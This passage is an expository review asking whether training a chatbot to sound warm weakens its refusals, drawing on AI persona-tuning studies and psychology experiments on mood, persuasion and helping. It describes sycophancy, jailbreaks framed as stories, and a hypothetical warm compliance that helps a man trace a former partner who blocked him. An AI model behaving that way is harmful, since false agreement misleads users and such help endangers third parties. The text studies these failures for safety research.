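# Whether tuning a language model for warmth erodes its resistance to harmful requests

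## What warmth, good mood and refusal mean here

A language model is a program that predicts and writes text. A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to hold conversations and carry out requests. Part of that further training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as a request for help in poisoning someone. Another part, often called persona training, shapes its manner. Developers increasingly want chat models to sound friendly, caring or upbeat, since millions of people now go to them for advice and company. In the University of Oxford study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out that developers who do this assume, without saying so, that they can change a model's style without changing anything else about it. For AI safety, the pressing question is whether a model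 that has learned to sound warm also becomes easier to talk into giving harmful help.

In one borderline request, a user writes that his former partner has moved away and blocked his number, that he is distraught, and that he needs her new address so he can speak to her once. Many people who send such a message mean no harm, but a few do, and the model cannot tell them apart. It could answer, "I can't help find the address of someone who has cut off contact." It could say it is sorry and that being shut out hurts, decline to find her address, and offer to help him write down what he wanted to tell her. Or it could offer the same sympathy, tell him he deserves closure, and explain how to trace her.

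These are a plain refusal, a warm refusal and a warm compliance. The warm refusal shares its decision with the plain refusal and its tone with the warm compliance. The fourth combination would be a curt set of directions for tracing her. Tone and decision are therefore separate variables, in the sense that any tone can go with any decision. Only experiments can settle whether training a model to change its tone also changes its decisions.

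### Warmth and its neighbours

The term "warmth" comes from social psychology. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people who meet a stranger judge whether the stranger means well and whether he or she can act on those intentions. Warmth is the perceived intent, which covers friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and competence is the perceived ability. They cite a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave students lists of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold". An intelligent person came across as wise if described as warm, but sly if described as cold. The stereotype content model builds on these two dimensions, and *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002) adds the hypothesis that competing with a group leads people to see it as cold.

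People also judge software on warmth and competence. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) ran nine studies with 3,300 participants and found both dimensions in people's impressions of virtual assistants, recommender systems and game-playing programs. They split warmth into morality and sociability.

Ibrahim and colleagues apply the idea to language models, defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This definition concerns the text and how readers interpret it, and does not imply that the model feels anything. To measure warmth from text alone, they use GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely a reply would be after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The more the friendly opening raises the likelihood relative to the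 other, the warmer the reply is scored.

In practice "warmer" has meant something narrower than the definition. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the Oxford study, includes the instructions for rewriting replies. The rewritten replies were supposed to use empathy, reassurance, caring personal language, an informal style and an inclusive "we", while keeping all factual content unchanged. Nearly all of this concerns sociability. An onlooker might see a firm refusal to help trace a frightened woman as warm in the moral sense, but the instructions do nothing to encourage it. They also call for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from validating a belief, but the two are closely related in ordinary conversation, so the instructions may change slightly more than tone.

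Good mood is one of several things that are easy to confuse with warmth. It is a pleasant state, often with no particular cause, and it doesn't always accompany warmth. A hotel receptionist can be warm to every guest at the end of a miserable shift, or curt with them after getting good news.

Empathy means understanding what a situation is like for someone else and responding in a way that fits. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, stress that its definition varies with context and that it involves more than surface warmth. A doctor who realizes that a patient asking about side effects is really asking about dying, and answers that underlying question plainly, shows empathy with hardly any warm phrasing. An automatic "So sorry to hear that!" is warm phrasing without empathy.

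Enthusiasm is energy and visible enjoyment. Personality researchers place it under extraversion; *The psychology of professional and student actors* gives "I have a lot of fun" as a sample questionnaire item. A football commentator can be enthusiastic about a goal without feeling goodwill toward anyone in particular.

Agreeableness needs a more careful definition because it covers both kindness and giving way to others. It is one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology, and its core motive, according to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, is to keep relations harmonious. A colleague who swaps shifts whenever someone asks, because saying no would cause friction, is agreeable. One common questionnaire divides the trait into six facets. *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics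 in predicting charitable donation* groups trust, altruism and tender-mindedness under compassion, and straightforwardness, compliance and modesty under acquiescence and politeness. A person can be high on some of these facets and low on others. For example, a nurse who sits with a patient in pain but refuses him a second dose of morphine is high on compassion and low on compliance. Developers want roughly this combination in a warm model that refuses harmful requests.

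Obedience is submission to an authority. A clerk who stamps every form his supervisor hands him is obedient, but that doesn't make him warm. EBSCO's *Compliance (psychology)* reserves "compliance" for a change of behaviour after a direct request, usually with some voluntary agreement. AI researchers use the word more loosely, saying that a model complies when it follows the prompt, for whatever reason.

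### Friendly and upbeat

Psychologists often describe feelings with two dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm or sleepy to activated. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, give the usual examples: "happy" is close to pure pleasantness, "excited" is pleasant and activated, and "relaxed" is pleasant and calm. They object that "positive affect" refers to excited feelings in one widely used scheme, yet over half of the articles they checked that relied on the scheme treated the term as if it covered every pleasant feeling. Readers of mood research therefore have to check whether the experimenters measured excited feelings or pleasant feelings in general.

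Researchers score single words in the same way. *PoKi* (2020), a study of children's poems, uses a word list with scores from 0 to 1 on each dimension. "Nice" scores .93 for valence and .44 for arousal, while "despair" scores .11 and .79.

A developer who asks for a "friendly" model and one who asks for an "upbeat" model may therefore want different things. "Take your time, we can go through it together" is pleasant and calm. "Amazing question, let's dive in!" is pleasant and activated. Warmth seems compatible with both. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of companion robots, people gave a playful cartoonish design and a serene meditative one nearly the same average warmth rating, 4.00 and 3.91, against 2.35 for a machine-like design. Those ratings were of the robots' looks, so they are only suggestive for text. But an experiment that makes a model's replies more excited and one that makes them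 gentler may not be testing the same thing, even if both results are called "positive".

### Sycophancy, harmful compliance and jailbreaks

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery where accuracy or good judgement calls for disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition, under which a model is sycophantic when it affirms a user's stated belief whether or not the belief is correct. They ask the model a question on its own, then ask it again with a wrong answer attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The increase in errors between the two rounds measures how much the user's belief influenced the answers.

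Harmful compliance is real help with a request that the model should refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get that help from a model that would otherwise refuse, for instance by putting the request in a story or inventing an official purpose for it. A model can also comply harmfully without a jailbreak, if someone asks directly and it helps.

One of these can change without the others because the tests call for different responses. The model should disagree with the user in the question about France, which contains nothing to refuse. It should decline a bare request for a poison recipe, which contains no opinion to agree with. In a jailbreak, it must also recognize the request despite its disguise. A model could therefore tell its user that London is the capital of France and still refuse the recipe, or bluntly correct a user's chemistry while helping him make the poison.

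Sycophancy and harmful compliance can overlap, though. Suppose the man looking for his former partner adds that she would be glad to see him. If the model accepts this doubtful claim, giving him her address starts to seem harmless, and agreeing with him leads directly to harmful help. This is probably the most natural way for sycophancy to lead to harmful compliance, but it can happen only when the case for helping depends on something the user has claimed.

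### How a model learns to refuse, and three ways to make it warmer

A language model first trains on a vast body of text, which teaches it only to continue what it is given. It has no settled habit of refusing until the developer instils one in later rounds of training, known as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample conversations, including some with good refusals, until similar replies become more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) describes Constitutional AI as replacing those human judgements with critiques and revisions that a model writes itself, guided by a written set of principles. Some products add a separate filter, but the model's own refusal is a learned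 tendency. The same numerical weights produce both refusal and tone, so later training on tone could in principle disturb refusal.

Researchers make a finished model warmer in three main ways.

**Fine-tuning** changes a model's weights. For warmth tuning, Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations with a chatbot, had another model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, and trained on the results. Their control, cold tuning, uses the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. If both versions went wrong in the same way, the cause would more likely be the extra training than the warmth. Shi and colleagues also use reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which changes the weights too.

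**A system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can use it to tell the model to be caring and informal. It doesn't change the model's weights, and developers can quickly reword it or switch it off.

**Steering** changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers record the activations for warm text and for neutral text, then subtract the neutral average from the warm one to get a direction, $v$. During a reply, they replace the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should make the output warmer and a negative one colder. Cheung and Yang estimate a warmth direction in a similar way, but use it to measure models rather than steer them.

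Each method has its own side effects. Fine-tuning can teach the model other features of the training conversations, a system prompt works partly through the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a large $\alpha$ can garble the text. The same result from two methods is therefore stronger evidence than the same result twice from one method.

### Counting refusals, and the two claims

The usual yardstick for refusal is the jailbreak rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered and did not refuse:

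$$\text{jailbreak rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered}}{\text{harmful prompts asked}}$$

A lower jailbreak rate is safer. Some researchers report the refusal rate instead, where higher is safer. Despite its name, the jailbreak rate often covers harmful requests that use no trick. Cheung and Yang compute it on 300 harmful instructions in ten categories, so each prompt changes the rate by a third of a percentage point. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If a model answered 30 of the 300 before warmth tuning and 45 after it, the rate rose from 10% to 15%, or 5 percentage points. The same change is a 50% increase relative to the starting rate, which sounds much larger.

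For a second set of prompts, Cheung and Yang count a reply as harmful if it lacks recognisable refusal wording. This could count a gentle refusal that never says "I can't" as harmful, and a change in tone would then look like a change in whether the model refuses.

Under these definitions, the opening question contains two claims. The first is that warmth raises sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with false statements more often after it is made warmer. The second is that warmth lowers resistance to harmful requests, meaning that the model more often gives real help where it should refuse, with or without a jailbreak. The Oxford researchers mainly set out to test whether warmer models are less accurate, then examined sycophancy as a further step and checked refusals only as a control. The psychological argument that people in a good mood examine messages less carefully can be used to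 support either claim. The claims need separate tests, using false beliefs for sycophancy and harmful prompts for refusal, because a warmer model could fail one and pass the other.

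## Whether good mood makes people examine messages less

The psychological argument rests on the claim that a good mood makes people examine a message's content less carefully. Psychologists call such careful examination systematic processing. They contrast it with heuristic processing, in which people form an opinion by a shortcut, such as trusting an expert or assuming that a long list of reasons must include some good ones. Social psychologists have tested the claim since the 1980s, mostly on university students.

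### How the experiments work

Experimenters cannot observe scrutiny directly, so they infer it from whether strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. They first put participants in a good or bad mood, for instance by asking them to write about a happy or an unhappy event. Then, in a supposedly unrelated study, everyone receives a case for a proposal they are inclined to oppose. Half get strong arguments and half get weak ones.

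Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010), in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, used a proposal to make students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. One strong argument cited a rise of over $6,000 in graduates' starting salaries at a university that had introduced such exams. The matching weak argument cited a lecturer's son who had asked his friends and found that over 55% of them liked the idea in principle. A careful reader should be impressed by the salaries and unmoved by the friends. The usual measure of scrutiny is therefore a gap:

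$$\text{gap} = \text{agreement after strong arguments} - \text{agreement after weak arguments}$$

If a good mood reduces scrutiny, the gap should be smaller among happy readers than among others.

Experimenters need both strong and weak arguments because a good mood might simply make any argument look better. Happy readers would then agree more with both kinds, and the gap in agreement between them would stay the same. In *Mood and persuasion*, their review of the early experiments, Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) point out that older studies usually had only one level of argument quality. Some of these studies found that people agree more with a message they read while eating, but these results don't show whether the food reduced scrutiny or just made the message more pleasant.

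Good mood can also work against a persuader, because a happy reader who skips the details gives weak arguments too much credit and strong ones too little. Schwarz and colleagues therefore warn that cheering up an audience may backfire when the arguments are strong.

### The basic result

Worth and Mackie reported in 1987 that strong arguments persuaded participants in a neutral mood more than weak arguments did, while participants in a good mood responded similarly to both. The experimenters also varied whether the message came from an expert. Happy participants gave the source's expertise slightly more weight than neutral participants did, but the difference was only marginally significant.

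In *Mood and persuasion: A cognitive response analysis*, Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) compared happy and sad people in two experiments with 162 women at a German university. In the first, most of the 87 women spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or an unpleasant event from their lives, then heard a tape arguing for higher student services fees. Among those who believed the tape was part of a study of language comprehension, sad women recommended an average fee of 54.00 marks after strong arguments and 48.75 after weak ones. Happy women recommended 51.11 after strong arguments and 56.43 after weak ones. A control group who described no event and heard no tape recommended 48.44.

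The thoughts the women reported were consistent with this. Among sad women, 31% of thoughts were favourable after strong arguments and 6% after weak ones. Among happy women, the figures were 14% and 16%.

The moods in Bless and colleagues' experiment were mild. On a scale from 1 to 9, women in the happy group rated their mood at 7.0 and those in the sad group rated theirs at 6.1, still above the midpoint. The design had nine groups, and each average comes from only about ten women. No group in a neutral mood heard the tape, so the experiment cannot show whether happiness reduced scrutiny or sadness increased it. Worth and Mackie's experiment is better evidence on that point because it had a neutral group.

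When the experimenters asked them directly, the happy women rated the strong arguments well above the weak ones (about 6.0 against 3.5 on a nine-point scale), and their ratings matched those of the sad women. They could evidently still tell good arguments from bad, but didn't use that ability when forming an opinion about the fee.

### From opinions to behaviour

Bohner and his colleagues used the same design in a field experiment at a public telephone in a German city, published in 1992. Half of the 52 callers found a one-mark coin in the booth, which pretests had shown to lift people's mood. An accomplice then asked to make her call first. She told some callers that her boss would be in his office for only another five minutes, and gave the others no good reason. Among callers who had found no coin, 92% let her go first when she had a good reason and 39% when she had none. Among those who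 had found one, the figures were 75% and 50%.

So the coin appeared to halve the effect of a good reason, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, and with about 13 callers in each group it could easily be chance. The coin also made little difference to how many callers granted the request overall (63% with it, 66% without), though whether good mood makes people grant requests is a separate question.

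In a second experiment, Bohner and his colleagues gave 64 students good or bad results on a bogus aptitude test to change their mood. An accomplice then asked each student to donate, either for wheelchair ramps or for a weaker cause, a separate library for disabled students. When her list of earlier donors was short, 88% of students in a bad mood gave for the ramps and 25% for the library. All the students in a good mood gave, whatever the cause. This is consistent with good mood reducing scrutiny, but each group had only about eight students, and a better argument cannot raise the rate when everyone in a group already gives.

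### Spotting lies

Detecting lies is a stricter test of scrutiny because there is a right answer. In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas describes an experiment he published with East in 2008. Participants watched a film that made them happy, sad or neither, then saw video clips of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were lying, and speakers could get free cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Sad viewers detected the lies better than chance, but viewers in happy or neutral moods did not.

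This result is better evidence that sad people are alert than that happy people are gullible, though it is often taken to mean the latter. Neutral viewers were already no better than chance, so a good mood had little room to make them worse. Forgas's other work shows the same lopsided pattern. In one experiment, people were more inclined to believe obscure claims printed in easily readable type. A sad mood removed this tendency, while a happy mood did not change it. In another, students witnessed a staged incident and a week later answered questions that mentioned a brown coat nobody had worn. Sad students were less likely than happy or neutral ones to add such false details to their memories.

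Forgas's clearest evidence that good mood itself makes people examine messages less comes from a study of nonsense sentences. He and two colleagues asked people to rate sentences such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Happy participants found more meaning in them than neutral or sad participants did, and remembered less of the text afterwards.

Some of the findings on trust concern a general shift towards believing people rather than a change in scrutiny. In a study of facial expressions, happy judges found smiles, neutral faces and scowls more genuine than unhappy judges did. Forgas explains this partly by the way a mood brings matching thoughts to mind. A person can become more trusting in this way without getting worse at telling honest faces from false ones.

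### Unable to think, or unwilling?

Psychologists have disagreed about why a good mood shrinks the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. One early explanation was that a good mood brings many pleasant associations to mind, which leave less mental capacity for the message. If so, extra time should help. Mackie and Worth (1989), in *Processing deficits and the mediation of positive affect in persuasion*, let people read strong or weak arguments either just long enough to read them once or for as long as they liked. With limited time, happy readers did not distinguish between strong and weak arguments. With unlimited time, they read for longer than neutral readers and did distinguish between them. The result held for two topics and two ways of inducing the mood.

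The main rival explanation is that happy people can think carefully but see no need to. On this view, people treat their mood as information about their circumstances, taking a bad mood as a sign that something needs attention and a good mood as a sign that all is well. People do seem to use their moods this way. Schwarz and Clore found in 1983 that people interviewed by telephone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because the question reminded people that their low mood was only due to the rain.

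If happy people only lack a reason to think, then giving them one should restore scrutiny without any extra time. Bless, Bohner and colleagues had tested this in their first experiment by telling some of the women to attend to the quality of the arguments. The tape ran at a fixed speed, so the instruction gave nobody longer to listen. Happy women who received it recommended 53.98 marks after strong arguments and 47.78 after weak ones, a gap of about six marks. Sad women who didn't receive it showed a similar gap of about five marks. The instruction seems to have helped sad women too, since the gap was nearly fourteen marks among those who received it.

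Schwarz and colleagues think this explanation also fits the reading-time result, because telling people to take as long as they like suggests to them that the experimenter wants a considered answer. They acknowledge that the women told to attend to the arguments may have thought for longer after the tape ended, which would weaken their case. Most later evidence is against the capacity explanation. *Affective Ingredients*, a review by Gasper and Spencer (2018), cites experiments in which positive feelings left mental capacity unchanged or increased it.

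In the second study by Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 75 women heard the tape, half of them while doing simple sums. The sums removed the advantage of strong arguments among sad listeners but made no difference to happy ones, presumably because happy listeners weren't examining the arguments anyway. This supports the idea that the advantage comes from thinking about the arguments, although the result fits both explanations.

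The other experiment separated a mood during the message from a mood afterwards. Bless, Mackie and Schwarz induced the mood either before people heard the arguments or later, just before they gave their opinion. Approval ran from 1 to 9:

| When the mood began | Mood | After strong arguments | After weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Good | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Before the message | Bad | 4.1 | 1.9 |
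| Before the opinion | Good | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Before the opinion | Bad | 3.8 | 2.3 |

People who became happy only after hearing the message gave more weight to argument quality than people who became sad after hearing it. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the happy group relied on an overall impression ("these were pretty good arguments") formed while still in a neutral mood. A good mood therefore encourages shortcuts both during and after a message, but it makes people less likely to notice bad arguments only if they are in that mood while hearing them.

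### When happy people scrutinize more

Both explanations imply that happy people will usually scrutinize messages less, but a third, the hedonic contingency view, implies that it depends on the message. It holds that happy people want to stay happy, so they avoid thinking hard about anything likely to spoil their mood and think readily about anything pleasant. Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*, tested this by varying how pleasant the message was. In their first experiment, happy people scrutinized a message more than neutral people did when it didn't threaten their mood. In their second, happy people scrutinized an uplifting message more than sad people did.

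The messages in the earlier experiments were about higher fees and compulsory exams, which are unwelcome news to students, so the happy students may have been avoiding an unpleasant subject. If that fully explains the results, good mood does not make people careless in general.

But happy people don't always avoid bad news. Gasper and Spencer describe research in which a good mood acts as a resource that helps people face unwelcome information that concerns them. In a study by Gasper and Zawadzki, people in a good mood sought more criticism when they needed help to improve.

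How closely people examine a message also depends on their expectations. In *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, Ziegler and Diehl (2011) varied mood, argument strength, the trustworthiness of the source, and whether the source spoke for a majority or a minority. Their results fit the idea that happy people expect the world to be pleasant and pay closer attention when it isn't. On this account, a happy person would examine an untrustworthy speaker more closely than a trustworthy one, and a sad person would do the reverse.

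The most radical revision is that a good mood encourages whatever way of thinking is most readily available, rather than any particular one, and a bad mood prompts people to stop and try another. Shortcuts are usually the most available, which would explain the standard result. Psychologists who hold this view have tested it by first getting people to think in a detailed way. Gasper and Spencer report that the usual effects then reversed, and happy people relied less on broad generalizations than sad people did. Defenders of the older theory reply that a habit of detailed thinking is a kind of prior knowledge, so happy people are still relying on what they already have. On either account, careful habits can apparently survive a good mood and may even benefit from it.

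### Some pleasant emotions increase scrutiny

The early experiments mostly treated good mood as one thing. Griskevicius and colleagues suspected that different pleasant emotions have different effects, because each evolved to deal with a different kind of situation. They asked 398 students to write about an event that typically produces one of six pleasant emotions, or about doing the laundry. The students then read strong or weak arguments for the comprehensive exam. Emotion made no difference to how persuasive the strong arguments were, but it did affect the weak ones:

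| Emotion | What students wrote about | Weak arguments compared with the laundry group |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | A joke or funny event | More persuasive (p = .018) |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | Looking forward to something good | More persuasive, borderline (p = .055) |
| Attachment love | Being looked after by someone | More persuasive, borderline (p = .062) |
| Contentment | Feeling full after a delicious meal | No clear difference (p = .23) |
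| Awe | Seeing a great view for the first time | Less persuasive (p = .034) |
| Nurturant love | Looking after a person or animal | Less persuasive (p = .032) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the emotion had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below .05. Several of these results fall just above or just below that threshold. Griskevicius and colleagues observe that most earlier experimenters had induced good mood with comedy clips, small gifts or happy memories, which tend to produce amusement, enthusiasm or attachment love. The standard finding may therefore apply to those emotions rather than to pleasant feeling in general.

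Nurturant love is the emotion closest to warmth, since it consists of tenderness and concern for someone else's welfare. The researchers predicted it would make people scrutinize messages more, because anyone caring for a child has to watch for danger. They expected attachment love, which is felt by the person receiving care, to bring trust and passive acceptance. The results went in the predicted directions, as attachment love seemed to make people more open to weak arguments and nurturant love seemed to make them less open.

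Sadness alone is unlikely to explain the effect of the nurturant-love task, although memories of caring can be sad because people often look after others who are ill or upset. When a separate group of students tried the writing tasks, the nurturant-love task produced some sadness (1.84 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 0.37 for laundry). But the attachment-love task produced slightly more (1.93) and had the opposite effect on persuasion.

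A second experiment, with 337 students, used short stories instead of memories. In the nurturant-love story, the reader sits by a playground and watches a neighbour's small daughter struggle up a step. The students then read a weak essay, supposedly by a Harvard professor, in favour of harsher grading. Students in the nurturant-love and awe groups again found the weak case less persuasive than a neutral group did. Enthusiasm made it more persuasive, and so did amusement, though that effect was only borderline significant.

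Whether nurturant love worked by increasing scrutiny is less certain. Students who had read the playground story listed no more thoughts about the essay than the neutral group (4.71 on average, against 5.12), and their thoughts were not significantly more critical. The researchers had also expected them to feel more responsible, but they did not. Griskevicius and colleagues raise the possibility that the emotion had biased students against this particular proposal. The second experiment cannot rule this out because it included no strong arguments, so careful readers and biased ones would have given the same answers. The first experiment gives some support to the scrutiny explanation, because students feeling nurturant love rejected the weak arguments and still accepted the strong ones.

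In both experiments, the message came from a stranger and had nothing to do with the person or animal being cared for. Someone who feels tenderly towards a child may be wary of a stranger's proposal but still believe whatever the child says. A warm conversation is more like listening to the child, which these experiments did not test.

### How large and how dependable the effect is

The effect of an emotion is small where it can be put on a common scale. In the first experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues, each significant difference from the neutral group accounted for 1% to 1.5% of the variation in students' opinions. In the second, the correlations between emotion and opinion were at most about .18. The gaps in the 1990 experiments look much larger, but averages from groups of about ten people are unstable, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

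Schwarz and colleagues called the basic pattern robust and easy to replicate. All but one of the papers they cited for this had Bless, Schwarz or Mackie as an author, and the exception was by Innes and Ahrens. Other researchers have since found the pattern too, and Gasper and Spencer conclude that numerous studies show happy people responding less to argument strength than sad or neutral people do. They cite Hullett's 2005 meta-analysis as support both for this conclusion and for an important exception to it, the hedonic contingency view, which holds that happy people examine pleasant messages more closely.

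How certain a mood makes people feel also matters, not just how pleasant it is. Tiedens and Linton found in 2001 that people relied less on the quality of a message when they felt emotions that come with certainty, including both contentment and anger. Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, pooled results from 6,805 participants and found that anger's effects were weak overall and depended on the strength of the arguments.

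According to Gasper and Spencer, mood seems to alter scrutiny mainly when people are moderately motivated and able to think about a message. When they care a great deal or hardly at all, mood tends to change how much they like the message, though some studies contradict this. Mood can also lose its influence when people realize their feelings come from something irrelevant, or when the task calls for care. In the 1990 fee experiment, telling people to attend to the arguments was enough to remove mood's influence.

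## Whether good mood and agreeableness make people grant requests

The persuasion experiments concern arguments, but a harmful prompt is a request, often made without an argument. Research on whether good mood makes people grant requests may therefore be more relevant to refusal than research on how carefully people examine messages. Its main drawback is that experimenters have mostly asked for small, harmless favours, such as a few sheets of paper.

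### Cookies and dimes

Isen and Levin published the best-known experiments in 1972, in *Effect of feeling good on helping*. In the first, they gave cookies to some of 52 male students working in a library and nothing to the rest. A different experimenter then asked each student to assist in a psychology study. Some students heard that the job was to help the participants. Others heard that it was to distract them, which the participants would find annoying. The table shows how many volunteered:

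| | Asked to help participants | Asked to distract participants |
|---|---|---|
| Received cookies | 69% | 31% |
| Received nothing | 50% | 64% |

Students who had received cookies were more willing to help but less willing to annoy people, which suggests that good mood doesn't simply make people say yes. However, each percentage comes from only about 13 students, and those without cookies were, oddly, more willing to annoy people than to help them. Chance may have exaggerated the pattern.

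In the second experiment, Isen and Levin left dimes in the coin returns of public telephones for some callers to find. As each caller left, a young woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers (88%), compared with one of the 25 who had not found one (4%).

Other researchers soon had trouble replicating such a large effect from a ten-cent coin. Blevins and Murphy repeated the dropped-papers experiment in 1974 and found no effect. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) describes two field studies in which an unearned reward made no difference to whether people then helped someone with no apparent connection to the giver. Levin and Isen themselves reported a successful follow-up in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, in which callers who found a dime were more likely to post a letter that someone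 seemed to have lost. But when Weyant and Clark repeated the lost-letter experiment in *Dimes and Helping* (1976), the dime had no such effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* acknowledges these problems but notes that many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern. So the 88% and 4% figures are unreliable as a measure of the effect's size, but the failed replications don't refute the general idea that a good mood makes people more likely to help.

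The dime experiment is also weak evidence about refusal, because nobody asked the callers for anything. They had to notice the papers and decide to help. A good mood could have made them more likely to help by making them more observant, without making them any more likely to grant a request.

### The wider evidence on helping

In *Positive mood and helping behavior* (1988), Carlson, Charlin and Miller reviewed the published experiments and concluded that good mood increases helping fairly consistently. They calculated the size of the effect in 61 comparisons between people in good and neutral moods. To find out why the effect varied, they had judges read how each experiment was run and rate it on the features that matter under six rival explanations.

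Several of these explanations imply that the effect varies with circumstances. If it depends on where people's attention is, good fortune should make people more helpful when it happens to them than when they see it happen to someone else. If a good mood works by giving people a kinder view of others, events that show human kindness should have the most influence. The mood-maintenance explanation, a relative of the hedonic contingency view of persuasion, holds that happy people help in order to stay happy, so they should be less willing to do anything unpleasant. The concomitance explanation treats extra helpfulness as a by-product of feeling good rather than a way to protect that mood.

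Experiments that varied the task support the prediction about unpleasant requests. Isen and Simmonds reported in 1978 that people who had found a dime were less willing than others to read statements they had been told would put them in a bad mood. In another experiment, researchers used false meter readings to influence how people felt. When the task was unpleasant, people with positive feelings helped less than those with neutral or negative feelings. The researchers had predicted this because they thought feeling good leaves people free to refuse.

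Many harmful requests would be unpleasant to carry out, at least for a person who thought about the victim. If happy people avoid tasks that would spoil their mood, as the mood-maintenance explanation holds, they should be more reluctant to grant these requests. But their mood would give them no such reason to refuse when they don't see the harm and the task itself is easy or interesting.

More recent evidence makes the link between good mood and helping look less dependable. In *Get the happiness out*, an online experiment published in 2023, researchers induced positive emotions in some participants and then let everyone divide money among several beneficiaries. The emotions had no significant overall effect on how much people donated, although they shifted donations towards the charity hosting the experiment. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis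 of emotions unrelated to the situation at hand, starts from the observation that their effects on helping are inconsistent across studies.

Bad moods can make people more helpful too. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2026) pooled 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found a small positive correlation of .13 between sadness and helping. This accounts for less than 2% of the variation in helping, but one would expect a negative correlation if pleasantness were what makes people generous. People may help because they feel cheerful, or because they are miserable and hope that helping will make them feel better.

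### When someone asks

Experiments in which a person makes an explicit request more closely resemble the case of a harmful prompt. According to van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt, several studies have found that people in a positive mood are more willing to comply than people in a neutral one. In one of these, from 1976, Isen, Clark and Schwartz gave householders a small gift of stationery. A stranger then telephoned, apparently by mistake, said she had no more change, and asked them to pass on a message. The gift made people more willing to help, but its effect faded within about 20 minutes.

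Milberg and Clark (1988) also found in *Moods and compliance* that people in a good mood complied more than people in a bad mood. But in the telephone-booth study by Bohner and his colleagues, finding a coin made almost no difference to how many callers let a stranger go first.

Pleasantness doesn't explain all of the evidence on requests either. Van Doorn and colleagues list fear, guilt, gratitude and embarrassment among the other emotions that make people comply. Guilty or grateful people probably comply because they feel they owe something, and embarrassed people because they want to repair their image. Gratitude also complicates the experiments with gifts, since a person who has just received cookies may feel obliged as well as cheerful. Having a different person make the request, as Isen and Levin did, reduces this problem but doesn't entirely remove it.

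*Asking Nicely?* (Forgas, 1998) reports the most informative of these experiments for this question. Forgas left folders of pictures or text on library desks to put students in a good or bad mood. A few minutes later, a stranger asked them for some paper, either politely or rudely. Students in a bad mood judged the request more critically and were less inclined to grant it. Mood made a larger difference when the request was rude.

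Forgas argues that people grant a polite, ordinary request almost automatically, so their mood has little effect on the decision. A rude request is unusual, so they have to think about it, and their mood then influences what comes to mind. A happy student might assume that a rude stranger is in a hurry, while an unhappy student might decide that he is insolent. On this account, mood has more influence when people think more. This differs from the explanation in the persuasion research, which is that happy people fall for weak arguments because they think less.

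The distinction affects what might prevent the problem. If happy people grant a dubious request because they have not examined it, telling them to look carefully should help. If they have thought about it and interpreted it charitably, more thinking may only produce more charitable interpretations. But Forgas mainly compared good moods with bad ones, so the result may come as much from unhappy students becoming suspicious as from happy ones becoming generous. Rudeness also differs from harm, since a student who overlooks a stranger's bad manners and hands over some paper has done nothing wrong.

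### Agreeable people and harmful orders

Agreeableness is a lasting trait, so it is arguably a closer human counterpart than a passing mood to a persona that a developer has trained into a model. Psychologists have used versions of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments to test whether agreeable people are more obedient. In the original experiments, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person, an actor who received none.

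Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, used results from a French version of Milgram's experiment staged as the pilot of a television game show. Each participant read out questions to a "contestant" in a closed chamber and punished every wrong answer with a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising to 460. The participant heard recorded cries of pain, then screams and pleas to stop, then silence. If the participant hesitated, the host urged them to continue up to five times, the last time by asking what the audience would think. In the standard version, 81% of participants continued to 460 volts.

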